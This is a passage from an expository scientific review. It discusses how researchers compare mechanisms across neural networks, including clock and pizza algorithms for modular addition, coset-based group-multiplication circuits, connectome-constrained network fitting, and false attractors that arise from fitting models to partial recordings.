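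It took another study to explain how the pizza network doubles the angle. Each unit responds most strongly to a midpoint in a particular direction, and in the network that Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, examined most closely, these directions were spread almost evenly round the circle. Adding up the units' contributions approximates an integral, with each unit supplying one thin rectangle under the curve:

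∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Here φ runs once round the circle. The integral depends on how evenly the units' preferred directions are spread, so rotating them all by the same angle would change every unit's tuning but not the integral.

Yip and colleagues also explained why the scores of supposed pizza networks can resemble a clock's. The networks use extra waves at twice each main frequency to correct the scores of nearly opposite pairs. A network can therefore average its inputs and still produce scores that barely depend on a − b, so distance irrelevance is weaker evidence of multiplication than it first appears.

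### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm, which they modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of equally spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number below 91 belongs to both sets.

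A prime modulus has no useful exact cosets, but waves provide approximate ones. In the table for p = 11, frequency 3 gives high scores to 3, 7 and 10, and frequency 7 gives high scores to 0, 3 and 6. Only 3, the correct answer, is in both groups. Adding the two rows widens the gap between its score and the next-highest score from 0.16 to 0.74. McCracken and colleagues prove that if frequencies are chosen at random, a number of them proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to keep the correct answer well ahead, with high probability.

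The trained networks fit this description well. In networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, the input to nearly every first-layer unit was one wave in a plus one wave in b. Replacing the units with fitted waves preserved accuracy across a wide range of training settings. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. With a modulus of 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to learn the frequencies that correspond to those cosets.

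McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, a procedure that explores a network of links and that programmers can implement in several ways. They accept that clocks and pizzas may compute their features very differently. This part of the dispute is therefore about the level of description. The clock and the pizza share an algorithm if it is described as "narrow down the answer with several waves", but not if the description includes how a network combines a with b.

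The template is enough to explain why a network gets the right answer and roughly how many frequencies it needs. It doesn't predict that a network cut down to one circle will fail on nearly opposite pairs, because that failure comes from averaging. Cao and Yamins's rule is to use the least detailed description that still produces the behaviour, so the description to use depends on which of these behaviours is being explained.

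*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, makes the stronger claim that trained networks don't use the clock at all. The team grouped the first-layer units by frequency and plotted each group's joint input for all 59² pairs. A clock should produce a circle, while a pizza should produce a filled disc. Networks with ordinary attention produced a disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variance. These included a network that Zhong and colleagues had released as a clock.

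They then trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each unit most. The results for the two kinds of attention were about 0.03 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. Both were at least 0.17 from a design that keeps the two embeddings separate instead of adding them. In that design, the joint input forms a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), and the disc is a flattened version of it.

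This is a claim about what the networks do, so choosing a level of description can't settle it. The evidence is strong for most of the activity but weaker for the part that matters most. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity over every combination of inputs and answer, the two kinds of attention overlapped but still differed clearly on average, with a distance of 0.78. They also report that a few units in networks with ordinary attention carry a wave in a + b, which requires some multiplication. Such a component could affect the answers even if it contributes little variance, as Qian and Pehlevan found in their memory networks. These networks with ordinary attention are probably mostly pizza with some clock mixed in. Removing the multiplied component and measuring the change in accuracy would show how much they rely on it.

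Neither account covers everything Zhong and colleagues found. By their strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. Others had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, and these would be a good place to look for exceptions to the template.

### When the coordinates are wrong

Networks learn multiplication modulo p as well as they learn addition, but earlier studies found waves of nearly every frequency in the multiplication networks, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent difference to the waves used in the analysis, which suited addition but not multiplication. Analyzed with waves suited to multiplication, the embeddings show only a few frequencies and the units fall into clear groups.

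The multiplication network uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 11, every number from 1 to 10 is a power of 2. For example, 5 is 2⁴ and 9 is 2⁶, so their product is 2¹⁰, which is 1 (5 × 9 = 45, which leaves 1 when divided by 11). The network adds the exponents 4 and 6 modulo 10. Researchers who compared the addition and multiplication networks wave by wave would have missed that both add on a circle.

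### One network, two explanations

Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing two rearrangements in a row has the same effect as a single one of the 120. These rearrangements form a group, as do the numbers under addition modulo p. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine two rearrangements and proposed that the networks use a generalisation of the clock method, in which they represent each rearrangement as a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with the matrix of each possible answer. A group has several basic sets of such matrices, called irreducible representations. For modular addition, these are rotations at different frequencies, apart from one trivial representation.

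Over 50 training runs, the networks learned different representations and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a family of circuits but which members each network uses is somewhat arbitrary. In the network they studied most closely, two representations explained about 85 per cent of the variance in the scores, and deleting the components they attributed to the matrix product ruined its performance.

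Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. In their account, a typical unit checks whether the combined rearrangement moves the card in place i to place j. One of its inputs depends on where the first rearrangement puts that card, and the other depends on which place the second rearrangement moves to place j. The two inputs cancel exactly when these two places are the same. The rearrangements that move a given card to a given place form a coset. The network identifies the answer by combining many such checks.

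If this explanation is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve the network, even though it trained without it, because a ReLU unit misses half the mismatches. The change reduced the average error across 128 networks from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of one of the two inputs reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both made no difference. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the simplest representation, where each matrix is a single number. They also showed that the scores had seemed to support matrix multiplication because counting shared cosets produces scores that correlate with those the matrix method predicts.

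Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. For one common representation, the weights contain five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and rearranging the cards rearranges these points in the same way. This explains why the units seem to involve both representations and cosets. In this account, too, no step multiplies two matrices. Chughtai and colleagues therefore seem to have been right about which representations the networks use but wrong about how the networks use them.

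Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every input. The program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks and ran three times as fast as checking every input. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55 per cent of networks, either Wu and colleagues' explanation is incomplete or the program's estimate is too cautious.

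Later work has developed the connection between the two accounts. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies mathematically how such representations emerge in a simplified form of training. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) considers networks that follow a sequence of operations. A network that stores a full representation matrix can distinguish every element that the representation distinguishes, but one that stores only where a single vector ends up can distinguish only cosets. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will contain exact or approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested the many groups between modular addition and rearrangements.

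The first two teams explained networks of the same design, trained in the same way. If the tasks or designs had differed, their papers could easily have been mistaken for evidence that networks find different mechanisms. Comparing two networks depends on explaining each correctly, and more than one explanation of a network may survive interventions, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found for a tiny network.

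### From small networks to large ones

Stander and colleagues report that they had access to every possible input, a small network and a complete mathematical toolkit for the task, but that reaching their conclusions still took extensive effort and the results surprised them. Nanda and colleagues say their own analysis took a great deal of manual work, and point out that larger models use more and larger circuits on harder tasks.

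The networks with k = 3 and k = 7 are a counterexample to the rule that different tuning means a different mechanism, so different tuning alone doesn't prove a different mechanism in models of any size. They don't show how often large models trained separately arrive at the same method. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement of numbers as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but that task is inherently circular, and most of what a language model learns has no such obvious structure.

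The activity of the multiplication networks looked disorderly until someone tried the right waves, which mathematicians had worked out long before. If two language models show different and similarly disorderly activity on a task whose structure is unknown, they may be using different algorithms, or the same algorithm in coordinates that nobody has tried.

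## Networks with the same wiring: fitting activity compared with training on the task

A connectome shows which neurons connect, and sometimes how strongly, but not how each neuron turns its input into firing. Two networks with one wiring diagram can therefore behave differently, as the 50 fly models did. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, asked what it takes to remove the remaining freedom. Their reference networks are simulated. The model has the same connections as the reference network but starts without its single-neuron parameters, such as gains and biases. Adding a gain g to the earlier formula for a unit's activity gives

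rᵢ = gᵢ f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ + bᵢ)

The gain scales a neuron's response, and the bias b shifts the point at which the neuron starts to respond. A network of 300 neurons has up to 90,000 weights, all known, and only 600 unknown gains and biases.

According to *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, the connectome is often not enough to determine the dynamics of a network that performs a given task. Fitting the model to recordings from a small subset of neurons can provide the missing constraints.

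### Right wiring, right answer, wrong activity

A network of three neurons, A, B and C, shows how this happens. A and B each receive an input of 1 and respond in proportion to their gains, a and b. C adds up their activity with weights of 1 for A and 3 for B, which are known from the connectome. The task is to make C's activity reach 4. In the reference network, both gains are 1.

Suppose a task-trained network starts with a = 2 and b = 0, so C is only 2. Training changes each gain in proportion to its influence on C, so b rises three times as fast as a. Training stops at a = 2.2 and b = 0.6 because the error in C is then zero, even though A is more than twice as active as it should be.

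| Network | A | B | C | C after silencing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Task-trained, wiring known | 2.2 | 0.6 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Fitted to A and C, wiring known | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Fitted to A and C, wiring unknown (one of many solutions) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In wide networks this freedom can be very large. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) froze all of a network's weights at random values and trained only the biases. They proved that a wide enough network can, with high probability, approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs this way. A recurrent version can follow any of a broad class of dynamical systems for a finite time. The proof relies on a huge random network containing, by chance, a smaller one that approximates the target, with biases chosen to switch off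 all the other neurons.

In one simulation, a network with 32,000 hidden units and fixed random weights learned seven image-classification tasks, using a different set of biases for each. On most tasks it did about as well as a network of the same size with all of its roughly 25 million parameters trained. Because the weights were the same for all seven tasks, one could not tell from the wiring alone which task the network was performing.

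Williams and colleagues also compared two ways of training 10,000 hidden units with the same frozen weights to recognise handwritten digits. One adjusted the biases, and the other only chose which units to switch off. The switching-off method kept about 4,500 units. Bias training left about 6,200 units whose activity varied appreciably between images, and the two sets overlapped only partly. Among units active in both networks, how much a unit's activity varied in one correlated at 0.50 with how much it varied in the other. Two runs of the switching-off method kept much more similar sets of units. Networks with the same wiring can therefore end up using similar units when they are also trained the same way, but this is little help in studying an animal whose learning procedure is unknown.

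Wiring can still matter in networks of realistic size, because the theorem's proof requires enormous widths. Williams and colleagues found that bias training failed to produce a sustained oscillation when the random recurrent weights were too weak. Sparse wiring may restrict the options further, as Lappalainen and colleagues suggested.

Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, tried to isolate what the wiring contributes. He ran the strongly connected core of the fruit fly larva's brain, 2,825 neurons, as a network without fitting any single-neuron parameters. He compared it with 1,000 rewired versions that kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections and its total outgoing weight. The ratio of the largest one-step amplification to the long-run gain was nearly the same in the real wiring (1.33) as in the rewired versions (1.31 on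 average). But when input arrived through only a few neurons, activity stayed within a fifth of the core in the real wiring and spread to two thirds of it in the rewired versions. At least in this model, the exact wiring strongly affects where activity goes. It would be useful to know whether this holds when neurons differ in their gains and biases.

### Which combinations the data determine

The three-neuron task requires the gains to satisfy a + 3b = 4 but does not constrain 3a − b. Training left 3a − b at its random initial value of 6, whereas in the reference network it is 2.

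*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) calls well-determined combinations of parameters stiff and poorly determined ones sloppy. For a least-squares fit, let J be the table of how much each measured quantity changes when each parameter changes. The eigenvalues of JᵀJ measure how tightly the data constrain each combination. If we measure only C, J has the single row (1, 3), and the eigenvalues are 10 for the stiff combination and 0 for the sloppy one.

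Real models rarely divide so clearly. Transtrum and colleagues report that in models from many fields, the eigenvalues fall by a roughly constant factor from one combination to the next, with no obvious cutoff. They explain that such models can still predict well when most of their parameters are unknown, because a prediction is reliable if it depends on the same stiff combinations as the data. In the example, doubling the input makes C reach 8 in both the reference network and the task-trained one, because C depends only on a + 3b. The task-trained network gets the activity of A wrong, because that depends on a alone.

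But recording A fixes a at 1, so b must be (4 − 1)/3 = 1. The fitted network now has the right activity for B, which nobody recorded. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that in full recurrent networks, too, recording a small number of neurons let the model predict the activity of unrecorded ones well above chance.

### How many neurons to record

The minimum number of neurons that must be recorded depends on the dimensionality of the network's dynamics, not on how many neurons it has. If the activity of 10,000 neurons consists of different mixtures of five shared signals, recording five well-chosen neurons can reveal all five. Adding another 10,000 neurons with new mixtures of the same signals wouldn't change that. The connectome links the signals to the unrecorded neurons because it shows what input each of them receives.

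But if a neuron is one of thousands that drive the recorded cells, its gain makes only a tiny difference to the recordings. A model could then have the right shared signals, and so the right input to that neuron, but misjudge how strongly the neuron responds. Predictions that are "well above chance" can therefore still be wrong about individual neurons, even when the population as a whole looks right.

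Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, had already argued, for recordings without a connectome, that a circuit's size matters less than the complexity of its activity. They estimated how many distinct activity patterns a task can evoke, given how smoothly activity changes as the task varies. The number of neurons needed to recover the overall shape of the activity grows with the logarithm of that quantity, which they confirmed in recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions. For noisy single trials with K-dimensional activity, M recorded neurons and P trials are roughly enough if both exceed K and

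SNR · √(MP) > K

where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. With 20 dimensions and an SNR of 0.1, 100 neurons require more than 400 trials, and 400 neurons require more than 100. The total number of neurons in the circuit does not appear.

Gao and Ganguli's result about the shape of activity assumes that the patterns are spread over the neurons more or less at random, so it is less reliable for circuits in which each neuron is active in only a few conditions. It also applies only to the signals that the neurons share. To infer the activity of a particular unrecorded cell, a researcher needs to know how that cell connects to the rest.

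The number of dimensions in real brain activity is uncertain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the number of reliably measured dimensions at about 30 in the worm *C. elegans*, a tenth of its number of neurons, and in the hundreds in zebrafish. Extrapolations for the mouse range from about 10,000 to about a million. The estimates rise as researchers measure more neurons, and they are limited by how varied the animal's behaviour was during the recording. A handful of recordings might therefore be enough for one simple task but far too few for everything the same circuit does.

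### Which neurons to record

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory also estimates which neurons to record first. In the three-neuron circuit, once we have recorded C, recording either A or B would determine both gains if measurements were perfect. With an independent error of 0.1 in each recording, however, recording A lets us calculate B to within about 0.05, while recording B lets us calculate A only to within about 0.32. A is also the better choice by the smaller eigenvalue of JᵀJ, which is 0.89 if we add A and 0.09 if we add B.

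A is the better choice because it varies more among the models that still fit. To keep C at 4, a must change by 3 when b changes by 1. The fly's Mi4 cell also differs between models that do the task about equally well, so one recording of it is enough to rule out the reversed models.

This advice depends on how good the model is. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016) reports that experiments chosen as optimal for an approximate model can expose details that the model leaves out. The model may then fit the data poorly and predict less accurately than before. In Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's simulations, the model can, in principle, match the reference network exactly. In an animal, the behaviour of the first neurons on the list might depend on a hormone or an electrical synapse that the connectome doesn't show. Recording them would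 still be informative, but it might reveal errors in the equations before it improves any prediction.

### What happens without the wiring

When Beiran and Litwin-Kumar repeated the inference without the connectome as a control, the model failed to predict the activity of unrecorded neurons. The last row of the table shows how a model can fit its data and still fail in this way. The model in that row matches A and C perfectly, but its weights onto C are 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 3, and B is twice as active as it should be.

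Recording every neuron would not fully solve the problem either. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* (Biswas and Fitzgerald, 2020) describes which weights can produce a given set of steady responses when f sets negative numbers to zero. At a steady state, each neuron's activity depends only on its own incoming weights, so the weights can be worked out one neuron at a time. A neuron with 300 possible inputs and 20 independent response patterns has 280 directions in which its weights can change without affecting any of those responses.

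Some of the other 20 directions are not fixed either. In Biswas and Fitzgerald's smallest example, a neuron with incoming weights w₁ and w₂ responds with 1 to the inputs (1, 1) and stays silent for (1, −1). The response requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, but the silence requires only that w₁ − w₂ be zero or less. The second weight must therefore be at least 0.5, so that connection exists and is excitatory. The first connection could be excitatory, inhibitory or absent. Silence only sets a limit on the weights or, when the weights are known, on the silent neuron's bias.

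The control shows that a good fit doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for unrecorded neurons. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar describe the sets of solutions with and without a connectome as qualitatively different. Fitting only a few neurons of a circuit whose wiring is unknown causes further problems, including mistakes about the dynamics.

### Two circuits from the fly

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also applied the method to reference networks built from two fruit fly connectomes, one of the larva's premotor and motor circuit and one of the adult's head-direction system. The wiring comes from real animals, but the activity the model has to predict is simulated.

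The larval circuit drives the muscles for crawling. Zarin, Mark and colleagues (2019) mapped 60 motor neurons and the 236 premotor neurons that drive or inhibit the motor neurons in *A multilayer circuit architecture for the generation of distinct locomotor behaviors*. By imaging the muscles, they found that forward and backward crawling use all the same motor neurons but in a different order. For example, muscles 15 to 17 become active late in forward crawling and early in backward crawling. Backward crawling is therefore a natural test for a model fitted only to forward crawling, because the wiring stays the same but the activity changes.

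Zarin and colleagues found no synapses from the motor neurons onto one another or onto other neurons in the brain and nerve cord. If that is right, recording other neurons cannot determine a motor neuron's gain or bias, because their activity does not depend on either. A fitted network could still predict the motor neuron's input and roughly estimate its response from similar cells. Recording the neuron itself, or the muscle it drives, would be a much better way to determine its gain and bias.

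The head-direction system, the fly's compass, seems an easier case because its activity is mostly a single bump. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* describes how EPG neurons carry the heading signal. They connect to PEN neurons, which help update the signal as the fly turns, and to Δ7 neurons, which pass it on to the other cell types arranged in columns. The number of EPG synapses onto each Δ7 neuron varies around the ring roughly as a cosine. With wiring this regular, the bump's position is a good guide to what the other neurons are doing. But neurons far from the bump may be silent, and a short recording in which the fly hardly turns would provide little information about their biases.

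Researchers have only partial wiring maps of mammalian brains. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* describes a dataset from mouse visual cortex that combines the positions, connections and activity of nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons. Many of these neurons' inputs come from cells outside the dataset, so the known wiring constrains a model less than it does in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's networks.

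### From the right activity to the right mechanism

If "mechanism" means the wiring diagram, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's model trivially shares a mechanism with the reference network, because they give it the same wiring. A task-trained network with that wiring also shares the mechanism, even if its activity is wrong. But in the three-neuron example, silencing A lowers C from 4 to 3 in the reference network and from 4 to 1.8 in the task-trained one. The influence of one neuron on another depends on the gain and the slope of f as well as the weight. Williams and colleagues found that training the biases, with the weights fixed, created oscillations by changing this effective influence.

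Fitting A and C corrected the effect of silencing A. The prediction of unrecorded activity is therefore real evidence about causal organisation, and much stronger than a good fit to the recorded neurons. But the example is linear. Add a neuron D that A inhibits with a weight of −2, and that has bias d:

D = max(0, d − 2A)

If A is 1 in every condition tested, D is silent whenever d is 2 or less. So if d is 1 in the reference network and −1 in the fitted one, the two networks can have the same wiring and, in those conditions, the same activity in every neuron, recorded or not. Silencing A then activates D in the reference network but not in the fitted one. A fitted network can therefore predict activity perfectly under the tested conditions and still be wrong about the effect of an intervention.

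An intervention can distinguish two models only if it reaches the part of the model that is in doubt and the measurement can detect the difference. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) compares two models of the retina that differ in which bipolar cells are ON and which are OFF, with the corresponding synaptic parameters also swapped. Holding one photoreceptor at each of four voltages did not distinguish the models (p ≥ 0.96). But the comparison used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the overall distribution of firing rates regardless of which cell has which rate, and swapping the labels of two groups need not change that distribution. Recording a cell of known identity would be a far more sensitive test.

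Further learning can also reveal differences between networks that look identical. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes two networks with different connections but the same hidden activity and output. Adding noise to their input does not distinguish them, but their outputs diverge when both start training on a new task. Predicting how an animal will learn therefore requires more evidence than describing its current neural activity.

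How a prediction is tested also matters. Williams and colleagues trained networks to predict the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system, from one of its three variables. Given the true signal up to the present, a network with 1,024 units predicted the near future almost perfectly (R² above 0.99). When fed its own predictions instead, it soon drifted away from the true signal, and so did a fully trained network. *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction* (2024) raises a similar concern about recovering a recurrent network's weights from its activity. In a chaotic circuit, losing track of the exact trajectory is weak evidence of a different mechanism, since even a tiny error in a gain would cause it.

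The most direct test of a shared mechanism in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's networks would be to silence neurons one at a time in both the reference network and the fitted one, especially neurons that inhibit silent cells, and compare how the remaining neurons respond. This is easy in a simulation, and the code and data behind their figures are public (*Dataset and code for generating the figures of publication* (2025)). If the fitted network matched the reference network across many such interventions, the two would share a causal organisation in a sense that matters to an experimenter, even if some of their gains and biases differed.

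## Fitting a model to a small part of a circuit

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar could predict the activity of unrecorded neurons from a few recorded ones because they knew the wiring. Researchers who study mammals usually don't know it, and they record only a small share of the neurons in a circuit. Many of them still fit a network to those recordings and look for attractors in it. They expect the network to get the overall dynamics right, but not every weight. This seems reasonable, because signals shared by a whole population should show up in any fair sample of it. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested this expectation on simulated reference networks in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*. The fitted networks got the overall dynamics right for some circuits but badly wrong for others, even when they reproduced the recordings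 almost perfectly.

### Two ways to keep a running total

An integrator adds up its input over time and holds the total, as a person does who weighs evidence before deciding. A single model neuron can't do this for long. Its activity decays with a time constant τ, which means that it falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value after a time τ. Neurons in a network can hold a signal for longer by exciting one another:

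τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu

As in the echo network, z holds the activities, J the recurrent weights and b the weights from the input u. The term −z describes how each neuron's activity would decay without input.

A line attractor integrates by feedback. Some patterns of activity excite themselves, and the eigenvalue λ of a pattern measures how strongly it does so. Feedback of strength λ opposes a decay of strength 1, so the pattern has a time constant of τ/(1 − λ). At λ = 1 the two cancel and the pattern lasts forever. A line attractor has one such pattern, and all the others decay quickly. It needs very precise weights, because λ = 0.99 gives a time constant of only 100τ and λ = 1.01 makes the activity grow without limit.

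In a feedforward chain, each pattern excites the next but not itself, so the signal persists by passing from one pattern to another. All the eigenvalues are zero, and a chain of D patterns can hold a signal for a time on the order of Dτ. It tolerates small errors in the weights much better than a line attractor does. Each pattern can involve every neuron, in which case a recording shows no obvious sequence.

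Qian and colleagues built one integrator of each kind, each with 500 neurons. In their chain, every pattern also drives the final one, which keeps the population's activity nearly low-dimensional, as in the line attractor. They recorded 25 neurons (5 per cent) in each network and fitted a latent linear dynamical system to the recordings. The model treats each recorded neuron's activity as a weighted sum of five hidden variables that change by a linear rule. It also received the true input signal.

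Both fits followed the recordings closely. Qian and colleagues interpreted them using the line attractor score, log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the longest and second-longest time constants. Researchers usually take a score above 1 to indicate a line attractor, because the slowest pattern then lasts more than twice as long as any other.

| Reference network | True time constants, longest and next | True score | Score of the fitted model |
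|---|---|---|---|
| Line attractor | 1,000τ and 1.25τ | 9.6 | above 6 |
| Feedforward chain | τ and τ | 0 | above 6 |

The fitted models therefore identified both circuits as line attractors, and only one of them was.

### What a missing neuron does to the estimate

To find the cause, Qian and colleagues removed the input and drove every neuron with independent noise of equal strength. Suppose the reference network has D neurons and a researcher records d of them for a very long time. The most probable weights for a linear fitted network of d neurons are then

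Â = PBSPᵀ(PSPᵀ + ρI)⁻¹

- Â is the table of estimated weights, with d rows and d columns.
- B is the table of true weights among all D neurons.
- S is the covariance of their activity, which records how strongly each neuron varies and how far each pair varies together.
- P picks out the recorded neurons, and Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged.
- ρ sets how strongly the fit favours small weights, and I is the identity matrix.

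When ρ is near zero, the formula gives the best linear estimate of the recurrent input to the recorded neurons, based on the activity of those same neurons. If the researcher records every neuron, P drops out, S cancels, and Â equals B. Otherwise, the fit attributes input from unrecorded neurons to recorded neurons that are active at the same time.

Two neurons are enough to show the damage. Neuron 2 drives neuron 1 with weight w, and there are no other connections. If we scale the noise so that a neuron on its own has a variance of 1, neuron 1 has a variance of 1 + w²/2, and its covariance with neuron 2 is w/2. Now record only neuron 1, the receiver. PBSPᵀ is w times the covariance, or w²/2, and PSPᵀ is the variance of neuron 1. With ρ near zero,

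Â = (w²/2) / (1 + w²/2) = w²/(2 + w²)

Neuron 1 has no connection to itself, so the correct self-connection weight is 0. For w = 4 the estimate is 16/18, or 0.89, which implies a time constant of τ/(1 − 16/18) = 9τ instead of the true τ. When neuron 1 is very active, neuron 2 is usually active too and about to send it more input. The fit leaves out neuron 2, so this input appears as a connection from neuron 1 to itself.

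A careful researcher could catch this particular error by checking the fit over longer times. The estimate depends only on how activity changes from one instant to the next. The correlation between neuron 1's activity and its own activity 3τ later is 0.18 in the true network but 0.72 in the fitted one.

A longer chain makes the check much less useful. If 500 neurons form a chain, each driving the next with a weight of only 1, and we record the last, the estimate is 0.96, which gives an apparent time constant of 25τ. The correlation after 10τ is 0.65 in the chain and 0.67 in the fit, a difference that noise in a short recording could easily hide. Qian and colleagues prove that if we record the last d neurons of a very long chain, the fitted network becomes a chain of d neurons in which the earliest one never decays and replaces everything upstream.

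### Why symmetric networks are recovered

If the two neurons drive each other, both with weight 0.9, the pattern in which they rise and fall together has an eigenvalue of 0.9 and a time constant of 10τ. The pattern in which they move in opposite directions has an eigenvalue of −0.9. Recording only one neuron gives an estimated eigenvalue of 0.81, which corresponds to a time constant of about 5.3τ. This is too short, but the circuit does have slow activity.

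In a symmetric network, where each pair of neurons has the same weight in both directions, the patterns do not interact. Each decays at its own rate, and a recorded neuron shows a mixture of them. The estimate is a weighted average of their eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest. Qian and colleagues prove a version of this for all normal networks, meaning those with BBᵀ = BᵀB, whose patterns lie at right angles to one another. They also show that a symmetric line attractor still looks like one under heavy subsampling, as long as its largest eigenvalue falls short of 1 by much less than the fraction of neurons recorded. With 500 neurons, a largest eigenvalue of 0.999 and all the others at 0.2, recording 25 neurons shrinks the longest time constant from 1,000τ to about 51τ. The others stay at 1.25τ, so the diagnosis is still correct. (The calculation assumes that the slow pattern is spread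 evenly over the neurons.)

A chain is non-normal, and its patterns feed one another. The two-neuron chain's eigenvalues are both zero, so no average of them could be 0.89. The excess comes from the covariance between the sender and the receiver, which wrongly appears as feedback in the fitted model.

Networks with low-rank weights can have the same problem. Qian and colleagues constructed examples with eigenvalues of zero in which a few patterns strongly amplify activity. A model fitted to recordings of 5 per cent of a rank-2 network had a false line attractor, and one fitted to 5 per cent of a rank-3 network had a false plane of nearly stable states. In both cases the fitted activity was almost indistinguishable from the recording.

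These are ordinary circuits. Most neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit them all, and *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics* (Müller, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) describes neural population dynamics as inherently non-normal for this and other reasons. A theorem about symmetric networks therefore offers little reassurance to someone working with a recording from a real brain.

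### Other methods and extra units

To check whether the estimator was at fault, Qian and colleagues tried four fitting methods on nonlinear reference networks with f = tanh. They used the estimator above; backpropagation through time, the standard way of training recurrent networks; FORCE, which corrects the weights while the network runs; and CORNN, which turns the fit into a problem with no misleading local solutions. Without input, the activity of the reference networks spiralled in to a resting state. The fitted networks, based on data from 5 or 10 per cent of the neurons, had the wrong attractors under all four methods. The typical error was a false limit cycle, a loop of activity that repeats for ever without input. This error can't occur in a linear network, because an eigenvalue above 1 would make the activity grow without limit. With tanh, the activity levels off and can settle into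 a loop.

Adding hidden units to stand in for the unrecorded neurons may not fix the problem. Qian and colleagues added 200 to a network fitted by backpropagation to 10 per cent of the neurons, and it still overestimated the eigenvalues. The fitted network had 250 units in total and the reference network had 500, so the experiment doesn't rule out that many more would help. But even if the fitted network has enough units to form a chain, nothing in the data pushes training to form one if feedback among the recorded units already reproduces the data.

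Dinc, Shai and colleagues (2023), in *CORNN*, had reported more encouraging results. Their reference network was in a state that behaved like a limit cycle, and they fitted it under several realistic handicaps, including unrecorded neurons and mismatched time constants. When they gave both networks a distracting input that was absent from the training data, the fitted network reproduced the reference network's response. This is consistent with Qian and colleagues' findings, because the reference network here did have an attractor. Fitting seems to detect real attractors well but is poor at ruling them out. A scientist who finds an attractor in a fitted model therefore needs to know how often the method finds one when the circuit has none.

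### The preference for small models

Recording more neurons would not necessarily have let the fitted model recover the integrator chain. A chain of five hidden variables can hold a signal for only about 5τ, so if the recorded activity lasts far longer, a model with five hidden variables can match it only by giving some pattern an eigenvalue close to 1. The model will then contain a line attractor even if the circuit does not.

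Researchers usually choose the number of hidden variables by taking the smallest model that explains a set share of the variance, such as 90 per cent. Qian and colleagues calculate that this rule would select at most two variables for either of their integrators. Researchers who use it assume that fewer dimensions make a simpler hypothesis, which rules out long chains before the fitting starts. Explained variance can't reveal the mistake, because the wrong model explains the variance very well.

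Small models can have an advantage, because a restriction that is true of the circuit can improve a model's predictions about interventions. Qian and colleagues cite experiments in which O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues stimulated the motor cortex of monkeys. Fitted models with unrestricted weights predicted the responses poorly, while low-rank models captured how quickly activity returned to its usual low-dimensional space.

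Qian and colleagues also tried to tell the integrators apart without fitting a model. They joined each recorded state to earlier ones, as dynamical similarity analysis does, and looked at the resulting shape. They saw no clear difference between the two circuits, so dynamical similarity analysis may have the same difficulty with such recordings.

### Stimulating a line attractor in the hypothalamus

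Direct stimulation is the natural way to settle the matter, and Qian and colleagues agree that it is the obvious way to validate an attractor. In the two-neuron chain with w = 4, the effect of briefly stimulating neuron 1 fades with time constant τ, while the fitted network predicts 9τ. Researchers have now tried direct stimulation on a line attractor they had first found by fitting a model.

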